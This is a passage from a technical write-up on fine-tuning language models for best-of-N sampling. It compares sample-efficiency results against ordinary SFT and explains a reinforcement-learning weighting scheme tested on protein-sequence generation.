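| Ordinary SFT | 15.8 | 46.3 | 53.7 | 59.8 |
| Designed for 16 samples | 14.5 | 50.9 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Designed for 64 samples | 13.5 | 49.4 | 59.3 | 67.6 |

The model designed for 16 samples needed 32 to reach the score ordinary SFT reached with 64, which would halve the compute for generation. The 7.8-point gain at 64 samples is just outside the margin of error. Its single answers seem slightly worse, though that difference could be chance. An operator who later stopped drawing many samples might therefore have been better off with ordinary SFT.

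Pass@N assumes the system can recognise a correct answer. Reliable program tests come close to this, but a reward model does not. With majority voting, which needs no check, the gains in supervised fine-tuning were only about 1 to 2.3 points at 64 samples, within the margin of error.

For best-of-N, the reinforcement-learning version multiplies each answer's update by N · q^(N−1), where q is the share of the model's answers with a lower reward. With N = 8, an answer that beats 90% of the others gets a weight of 3.8, while one in the middle gets 0.06. The model therefore learns mainly from its best answers and is barely penalized for bad ones. Ousherovitch and Tewari tested this version only on generating protein sequences. In one of the two tasks, the model trained for best-of-8 did worse than the ordinarily trained model with a single sample (5.67 against 7.26) but better with 32 samples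 (9.94 against 8.89). The reward was an exact formula, so the experiment does not show how the method would work with a learned reward model, whose mistakes it might reinforce.
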